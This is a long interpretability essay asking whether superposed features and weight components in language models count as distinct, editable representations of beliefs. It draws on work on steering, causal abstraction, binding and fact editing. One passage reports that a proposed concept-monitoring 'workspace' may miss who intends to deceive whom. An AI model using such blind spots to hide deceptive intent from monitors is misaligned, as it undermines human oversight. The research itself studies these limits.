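**e** · (**x** + *a***d**) = **e** · **x** + *a*(**e** · **d**)

**e** · **d** is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a push of size *a* changes the other reading by *a* times that cosine.

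Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, so a push of 10 shifts a typical reading by about 0.16. To lift an absent feature past a threshold of 0.5, the cosine has to be above 0.05, or 3.2 times its typical size. About 690 features in a million meet that condition. The number rises steeply with the size of the push:

| Size of push | Typical shift in another reading | Absent features lifted past 0.5, per million |
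|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 55,000 |

These figures assume that nothing else is active. If fifty other features are active at strength 1, their noise alone lifts about three in a million absent features past the threshold. A push of 1 raises this to about four in a million, since it adds just one more feature of ordinary strength. A push of 10 raises it to about 4,500 in a million.

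A researcher who knows which features are active can protect them by removing the part of the push that lies in the space spanned by the fifty active directions. The fifty readings then do not change at all. If the directions are random, the push loses only about 50/4,096, or 1.2 per cent, of its effect on its own target. This method cannot protect all the absent features too, because their directions span the whole layer and removing that part would leave nothing of the push. The researcher also has to work out a new correction for each state.

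Real feature directions are not random. Templeton and colleagues found that the directions close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge belonged to features for particular places in San Francisco. If one of these had a cosine of 0.3 with the bridge direction, a push of 10 along the bridge direction would raise its reading by 3. This isn't obviously a side effect, since ordinary text about the bridge probably activates the San Francisco features too.

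### What the later layers do with it

The next ReLU removes a shift that stays below the threshold, but one that passes it can grow, because the unit it switches on may feed many others. In a crowded layer, the edit can also produce the wrong feature. In the pentagon, if C is added to a state with A at equal strength, the readers detect B and neither A nor C.

Normalisation causes a different error, in which features that are present can read as absent. Fifty active features of strength 1 with random directions make a vector about 7.1 long, and a push of 10 lengthens it to about 12.2. If the next block rescales the vector to its old length, every reading shrinks to 58 per cent of its former size. The number of absent features above the threshold of 0.5 then falls back to about three in a million. But the features that are present have readings of around 0.58, and noise takes about a quarter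 of them below the threshold.

Overlap between directions doesn't cause the shrinking. Even if all the directions were at right angles to one another, a push of 20 would reduce the other readings to a third of their previous values, and all fifty features would drop below the threshold.

### From the Golden Gate to Texas

In the best-known edit of this kind, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the direction affects what the model writes, but the edit was far stronger than any activation in ordinary use.

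A less famous example from the same work is more informative about selectivity. The researchers showed the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped a latent for addition to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the program returns the sum of its two inputs. It still gave the inputs as 1 and 2, so the edit seems to have changed the operation and little else. Another latent responded to errors in code. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its mistake. These are individual demonstrations, though, and the researchers did not record what happened to the other latents.

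Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did check some of the other features. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, by building an approximate copy in which 30 million sparsely active features replace the neurons. From this copy they drew attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to one another and to the output for a given prompt. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin".

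The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

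This is good evidence that one can change the state and keep the request for a capital. The researchers also chose their groups and labels before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But they edited hand-assembled groups of related features, not single features. Their method also holds some features at preset values, which makes part of the agreement with the graph automatic, so they rely most on the changes in the model's output. The examples are also successful cases, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

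Swaps in the same experiment needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not stand for a US state. An edit seems to work more easily when the rest of the network's internal state is already set up to use the new feature.

### Steering against the grain

Steering often has to work without that advantage. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether various methods could get a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. They used two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For most methods, Wu and colleagues also measured detection, as the probability that a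 text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. The averages for some of the methods were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
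| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect the concept from activations.

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, probably because a good reader's weights don't have to point along the feature's own direction. In the "French" and "bridge" example above, the exact reader for "French" has the weights (1, −0.75). A push of 10 along the "French" direction raises the "French" reading by 10 and doesn't change "bridge". The same push along the reader's weights, rescaled to length 1, raises "French" by 12.5 but lowers "bridge" by 7.5. The two features overlap equally in both cases, so the drop in "bridge" comes from pushing in the wrong direction.

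The same goes for much of the SAE's poor score. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction to the same layers, and it scored more than three times as high. Adding one direction can therefore work much better than it did with the SAE, despite overlap with other features. However, ReFT-r1 learns its direction partly from the answers it is supposed to produce, so that direction may blend several features.

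Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the benchmark had used badly labelled latents. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved, perhaps because the new labels were simpler, and still scored higher than SAE steering. Easier concepts may explain part of SAE steering's gain over its original scores, but choosing better latents clearly helped.

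They also found that SAE steering now introduced the concept almost as well as prompting did. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from unintended effects, with answers being less fluent or following the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage".

Wu and colleagues found that, as in earlier studies, stronger steering made the answers follow the instruction less well, whichever steering method was used. In the earlier layers, very strong steering even made the concept itself less prominent. Overlap could explain this, but so could normalisation. An answer mostly about bridges may also leave less room for what the user asked. Scores for the finished text can't distinguish these causes, but measuring the other features before and after the edit could, because overlap would raise some readings and lower others, while normalisation would shrink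 them all by the same factor.

Joshi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mueller and others on how entanglement between features limits attempts to edit a single feature. They also mention that some linear probes detect a property very accurately, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

### Was the feature active or idle?

Functional discreteness also requires that an item can be active on one occasion and idle on another, even though it is present both times.

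A feature can be idle even though the weights are fixed and a feature of a given strength always sends the same amount to a given unit. If other inputs hold that unit far below its threshold, the ReLU gives zero with or without the feature, so nothing later depends on the feature's contribution to that unit. Language models also have attention layers, which move information from one word to another and may not move the feature.

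An experiment on rhyme comes close to showing that a feature can affect the output at one position and have no effect at others. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", trying the edit at one position after another. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. But the planning features occur naturally only at the line break, so the experiment doesn't show that a feature can have no effect at a position where it occurs naturally.

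Joshi and colleagues warn that most experiments measure an edit's average effect over many prompts, which doesn't determine its effect on any single prompt. If removing a feature makes an answer more likely on half the prompts and less likely by the same amount on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the feature affected every prompt's result. They consider claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

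This warning seems too pessimistic when the edit is a specific change to some numbers. A network without random steps does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so a researcher can rerun the episode with only that change, which nobody can do with Inspector Clouseau. The warning is more convincing when the claim is about removing the concept of Texas, since several different numerical edits might count as removing it.

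A rerun can still mislead if there are two routes to the same conclusion, as with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train. Haiku seems to have a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through "Texas". If it still answered "Austin" without "Texas", this would not prove that "Texas" had played no part in the original answer.

Suppose a unit responds when its input is above 5, and two features each send it 6. Removing either one alone doesn't stop the response, so measuring only the response would suggest that neither contributed. The unit's inputs show that both did. Researchers can inspect every such input in a network, so they can often determine definitively whether a feature contributed to a single unit's response. Over many layers, it is harder to determine what each feature contributed, because later units don't simply add the contributions together.

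### Manipulability on the cheap

Whether an edit changes only one feature depends on how we divide up the state. If we may divide it however we like, almost any network passes the test. Suppose that a layer has only one unit, with these values for four kinds of text:

| | About a bridge | About a tower |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7 | 3 |
| German | 2 | 9 |

One could claim that this layer has one token for the language and another for the subject. For a French text about a bridge, replacing 7 with 2 changes only the language. For a French text about a tower, replacing 3 with 9 does the same. The later layers then respond just as they do to German texts on the same subjects, because they receive exactly the same numbers. This would work with any four different values.

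In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind about causal abstraction. On this approach, a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that matching changes to both have matching effects. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

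The result also holds to some extent in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so that "Kristi gave it to" should continue with the other person's name. Their algorithm has one internal variable, for the order of the names. They took this variable's value from one sentence, inserted it into a language model's run on another, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a flexible enough mapping, the answers matched the predictions almost perfectly, even in models with random weights that could not do the task.

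Requiring the mapping to be linear blocks the trick, because the same change must then turn French into German whatever the text is about. The one-unit layer fails this requirement, since the change needed is −5 for bridges and +6 for towers. In the experiments with names, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The restriction also fits how the network computes, because a unit in the next layer takes a dot product, so its input depends only on the activations along one direction. But linearity doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the original task right, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task itself.

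Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) are more permissive in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They accept that unrestricted mappings provide real control, including the ability to change one variable without changing the others, and they are willing to call this implementation. But they think it will often explain little unless the mapping also predicts what the network does with new inputs. The flexible mappings no longer worked well when the test sentences contained new names.

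Unrestricted mappings are also a poor way to identify tokens. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, under some mappings, an operation that one could perform on the network carries the content, rather than a region of the network's possible states. An operation that nobody has performed is not an object in a layer that later units can use.

The Texas experiment is much less open to this objection. The "California" features came from a prompt about Oakland, and adding them while the model processed a prompt about Dallas made it give California's capital, without a mapping trained to produce that answer.

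### How much side effect is too much?

An edit to one feature can change every unit in a layer and still leave the other features as they were. Similarly, changing "Texas" to "California" in a text file moves every later character five places along, but we still say that only one word has changed, because the others read as before. A program that looks up a later word by its position in the file, though, would now find the wrong text. Even in a file, whether the rest stays the same depends on what reads it.

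The file does have one advantage, because its other words stay exactly the same after any number of edits, while pushes on overlapping features leave small errors that can add up. But if distinct tokens had to be perfectly isolated, ordinary devices would not have them. In many computer memory chips, accessing one row of cells very rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, and we still say the chip has separate bits. Human memories also interfere with each other. People who learn a list of words often become worse at recalling a similar list they learned before. If such effects ruled out distinct tokens, Henry could not simply forget where the car keys are, and propositional modularity would be false of people whatever kind of network their brains contain.

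It seems fair to test features at the strengths they reach in ordinary use, just as we judge a memory chip at normal rates of access. At those strengths, features that are present should remain readable in nearly all the states that occur, and few absent features should appear to be present. Fifty active features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions meet this standard, but the five features of the pentagon do not. AxBench doesn't show which of these cases a real layer resembles, because it rates the text and not the readings of other features. The Texas experiment measured other features and found them largely unchanged, but it covered only a few groups of them and used pushes that went below zero.

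## Can superposed features make a whole proposition explicit?

A feature such as "bridge" or "Texas" resembles a concept, while the content of a belief is a whole proposition, such as "the bridge is in Texas", which unlike a concept can be true or false. A layer could therefore contain tokens of "bridge" and "Texas" without containing a token of that proposition. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument was about propositions, so features bear on it only if a network can combine them into something with propositional content.

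### The duck and the capybara

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a duck and a capybara. If a network has a vector for each animal, the sum of the two vectors can represent a scene that contains both. But a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a duck on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara on a duck. Adding a feature for "on top of" doesn't help, because it is present in both scenes. Later units can't distinguish the scenes from that vector, since they receive the same numbers for both.

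A network could instead have a separate feature for each combination, such as "duck on top" and "capybara on top". This works for a few animals, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the number of features that natural language would require "hopelessly large". If the network learned each combination separately, it also couldn't represent one that was missing from its training data. It needs a general way to attach things to positions, which researchers call binding.

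### Multiplying roles and fillers

Smolensky's scheme of 1990, the tensor product representation, gives each position in a structure a vector called a role and each thing that can occupy a position a vector called a filler. Binding multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. Suppose that "duck" is (1, 1), "capybara" is (1, −1), the upper position is (0.8, 0.6) and the lower position is (−0.6, 0.8). Each bound pair then takes up four units:

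| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck in the upper position | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| capybara in the lower position | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| whole scene (sum) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

To find what is on top, we take the dot product of the upper role with units 1 and 2, then with units 3 and 4. The results are 0.16 + 0.84 = 1 and 1.12 − 0.12 = 1, and (1, 1) is "duck". The same steps with the lower role give (1, −1), which is "capybara". If the animals swap places, the four units hold 0.2, 1.4, −1.4 and 0.2, and the upper role gives (1, −1). Recovering a filler this way is called unbinding, and it can be exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

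The drawback is the size of the bound pairs. If fillers have 1,000 numbers and roles have 20, each pair needs 20,000 units. A network with narrower layers has to compress the products, so the bound pairs overlap like other superposed features.

Matrix binding gives each position its own fixed table of weights. If **x** is the animal on top and **y** the animal underneath, the scene is

**r** = A**x** + B**y**

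where A and B are the two tables. This is closer to the tensor product than it looks. For the upper role above, binding turns any filler (*f*₁, *f*₂) into (0.8*f*₁, 0.6*f*₁, 0.8*f*₂, 0.6*f*₂), which is also multiplication by a fixed table. With a fixed list of roles, then, tensor products are a kind of matrix binding.

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that an SAE trained on such vectors would probably find two "duck" directions, one for each position, and that nothing in its feature dictionary would show that they concern the same animal. They call these duplicates echo features.

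### References between words

A language model keeps a separate activation vector for each word position, so it can also represent "duck" at one position and "capybara" at another, and record how the two are related.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence of such a method in 2023. In the models they studied, two words count as bound if their vectors nearly match within a particular subspace. The shared part is an identifier that links the two words but has no meaning of its own. Wattenberg and Viégas note that these identifiers could vary almost randomly from one text to the next, so a search for recurring, meaningful directions might miss them.

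A model might also use something other than identifiers. Suppose it reads that Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and must then say what Pete loves. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways it might find the answer. A positional mechanism looks up the second pair because Pete appeared there. A lexical mechanism looks up the pair that contains the word "Pete". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that came from "jam" back to that word. Most earlier work had assumed the positional mechanism.

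### Evidence from language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks learn to use tensor products without being designed to. They fitted the tensor product formula, followed by a linear transformation, to a network's vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

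Their largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms and turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer. When the roles suited the task, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

The researchers also edited single bound pairs. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, an average of 90.3 per cent succeeded.

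These results could also come from a network with a separate, unrelated feature for every pair. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. In nearly all the networks, the formula still predicted the vectors for the missing pairs far better than it could have if the pairs were unrelated. So the networks seem to combine roles and fillers systematically.

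This is strong evidence of binding, but it comes from narrow tasks for which the researchers chose the roles in advance. The formula can also fit several binding methods, including matrix binding, so its success doesn't show which one a network uses. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are only approximately symbolic.

Binding can also be missing from the part of a vector where concepts are easiest to read. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a "workspace" that other researchers had proposed monitoring to see what a model is thinking. It consists of directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word, and it accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the activations. A monitor would have to distinguish a model that intends to deceive its user from a user who intends to deceive the model, but both cases involve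 the same concepts.

Dawlah and colleagues tested three models on sentences that varied who did what to whom independently of word order. A linear probe on the full activation vector identified the roles almost perfectly in all three. A probe on the workspace alone did worse than one on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the workspace damaged binding specifically in only one of the models. A list of active concepts can therefore omit the binding even when the rest of the vector contains it.

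### Is the bound whole a separate token?

Geometrically, a bound pair is another pattern in the sum. The pattern for "duck in the upper position" has a dot product of 2 with the first scene and 0 with the scene in which the animals have swapped places. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to terms in a sum therefore also applies to bound pairs, as does the reply that a later unit can respond to such a term. If some part of the network does respond to a bound pair, there is as much reason to count the pair as a token as there is to count "duck" as one.

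The proposition that the duck is on the capybara takes two bound pairs, however, and this causes a problem when the layer also represents a second proposition with the same two roles, such as a fox on a horse. The sum then has a duck and a fox in the upper position, and a capybara and a horse in the lower one. A duck on a horse and a fox on a capybara would produce the same sum, so a network could still recover every bound pair from it, but not which pairs belong to the same proposition.

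Giving each proposition its own roles solves this. McCoy and colleagues did this for sentences with two clauses, such as "The captain helped the baker, and the sailor called the poet", by defining roles as word positions. They edited the vector at the final full stop to replace one noun, and a decoder could usually recover the sentence with only that noun changed. The decoder was a separate network trained to do this, so the result shows that one vector can hold two propositions distinctly, but not that the language model reads them from it.

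A network designed for this can even remove one proposition from a sum. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a memory that binds each fact to a key and adds the results into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. With five facts in memory, average recall was 82.5 per cent. After the researchers subtracted one fact's contribution, recall of that fact fell to 4.3 per cent, which is chance level, while recall of the other four was 84.1 per cent. All five facts shared the same numbers, so superposed propositions can meet the requirement of being individually manipulable. But this memory's fixed keys let the researchers recompute exactly what to subtract, and nobody has a comparable method for everything a language model represents.

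If a model instead binds words through identifiers, the proposition consists of two vectors at different word positions and the match between them, rather than a term in any one vector. The proposition can still satisfy Dennett's definition, since the match is a physical fact about the system and an attention layer can respond to it. A file split into blocks on a disk is also one item because of what connects its parts. But an inventory of the features at a single word position would not include the proposition.

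### Chalmers and thought logging

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to find out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes towards them. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a war has begun is different from one that has war as its goal.

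Chalmers calls the long-term aim thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects this to take decades. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, the proposal covers "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have.

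SAEs provide part of what such a log needs, because they don't need a predefined list of concepts. Running one on every word would produce a log of active features, and perhaps of active concepts. Some latents may even stand for propositions, such as "this code is unsafe". But Chalmers doesn't think every proposition could have its own latent, and it isn't clear that latents distinguish goals from beliefs. Some latents don't seem to be concepts at all. For example, a latent for sycophancy is active when the model flatters someone, but people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy.

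Chalmers suggests combining SAEs with probes that detect binding. In 2024, Feng and colleagues built a system of this kind for short texts about people and places. One probe found names, another found countries, and a third determined which belonged together, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The system handles only the kinds of proposition that the researchers chose beforehand, so it lacks the open-endedness that makes SAEs attractive.

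### Editing a stored fact

All these methods read what a model represents at one moment, but beliefs last longer than activations. Chalmers therefore places active judgments in a network's activations and unused beliefs in its weights. Not every unused belief could have its own part of the weights, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and there are infinitely many beliefs like that. So researchers looking for separate items in the weights have to look for a core of stored facts from which the other beliefs follow.

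The same geometry that limits editing a feature also limits editing one of these facts. Suppose part of a layer turns a landmark's vector into its city's vector. To move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, we add weights that output the "Rome" vector minus the "Paris" vector when the input has a component along a chosen direction. If the vectors for the tower and the Louvre overlap, we can choose a direction orthogonal to the Louvre's vector, just as the exact reader for "French" was orthogonal to "bridge". But if the other landmarks' vectors span all the layer's dimensions, any direction that moves the tower also changes the output for at least one other landmark.

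In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues made an edit like this in the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restored them one part at a time to find which layers mattered most for the answer "Paris". They then changed the weights of a middle layer so that the model would answer "Rome". Chalmers reports that the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, a related answer that the edit had not targeted.

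But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately, although they express the same concept. Chalmers concludes that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition. It seems to have changed a one-way link from the tower to its city, whereas the proposition that the tower is in Rome has no such direction.

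One could reply that people also remember things better in one direction than the other. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has not encoded from facts it has encoded but cannot recall, and notes that the model can recall some encoded facts only if it reasons before answering. A failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing, and a model that stops giving an answer may not have lost the fact.

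Several projects in 2026 gave networks dedicated places for facts instead of looking for them in ordinary weights. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) describes writing single facts about a user, such as where they took their dog, into selected columns of a model's weights. Recall was 23 per cent after 20 training steps on questions about a fact, and 96 per cent after 60. When the change to the weights was shrunk to 90 per cent of its size, recall was still 88 per cent, but at 70 per cent it was only 8 per cent. The fact therefore went from present to absent fairly abruptly, although the weights changed gradually. To gain a single belief, a network must also keep its other beliefs, and testing recall of the new fact can't establish that it does.

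Recall is also a limited test of belief, because a belief should be available for reasoning. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports on networks with a dedicated set of memory parameters. Deleting a random quarter of those parameters left recall of single facts at 99.7 per cent, but accuracy on new questions that required chaining two facts fell from 80.7 to 52.4 per cent.

A proposition can't always be deleted alone, even when each fact has its own record in an external database. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely produced deleted facts from their own weights, at an estimated rate of 0.11 per cent, but that a deleted fact could survive if another record expressed it in different words. Forgetting a proposition sometimes means deleting several records, just as someone who forgets having unplugged the phone must also forget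 having unplugged something.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights that act separately, without starting from a particular fact as fact editing does. In the Clouseau example, a unit's weights (4, 2, 4, 2) were the sum of a link from the train (3, 3, 3, 3) and a link from the hotel (1, −1, 1, −1). Someone who knew only the totals could split them in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition tries to find the right split from how the network behaves.

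*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components add up to the original weights, that each be simple, and that the network need as few of them as possible for any one input. An earlier 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated how much each component mattered for an input, kept only the most important ones, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. The stochastic method instead learns to predict which components the network can do without, and tests these predictions by removing random amounts of those components.

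Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a harder test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components to remove. Only removing them all at once would miss some mistakes. For example, if two components push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing even though the network uses each of them.

They applied the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Each component reads one direction from a layer's input and writes another to the output, with a strength that depends on how far the input extends along the first direction. The model had about 10,000 working components and needed an average of 205 per word position. This looks much like what Ramsey and colleagues thought distributed networks lacked, since a component can be active on one occasion and idle on another while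 the weights stay the same.

The components also seem to depend less on the researchers' choices than SAE latents do. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components eightfold, the number the method used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Comparable dictionaries of activation features grew roughly in proportion to the space available.

However, the components are not cleanly separate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that the method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly idle components whose removal changed the output drastically. The researchers don't think a decomposition must resist such searches completely, because even irrelevant components can add up to harmful noise in rare combinations. That seems reasonable,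 but they still wanted this decomposition to resist them better than it did.

They also edited one component by hand. It responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and they changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components.

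Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right. Their method ties each component to a feature in the activations. They tested it on models as large as Qwen-3-8B, decomposing one table of weights in each. They removed the components that most affected a chosen feature, then measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all the others. In Qwen-3-8B, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components. With the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the ratio was 0.9 times as high, which is no better than chance.

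Even the better method had a ratio of only 0.053, so by this measure the other features changed about nineteen times as much as the target.

These components also store something different from a belief. In GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found a component that reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and passes its output mainly to another component, which writes features for news in general. Together they come close to storing the information that NBC is a news organisation. But they handle ABC and Fox in the same way, so removing the two components would probably weaken the link to news for all three. Henry could forget where the car keys are without forgetting where anything else is, but this pair works more like a general rule, which a network can lose only for everything the rule covers.
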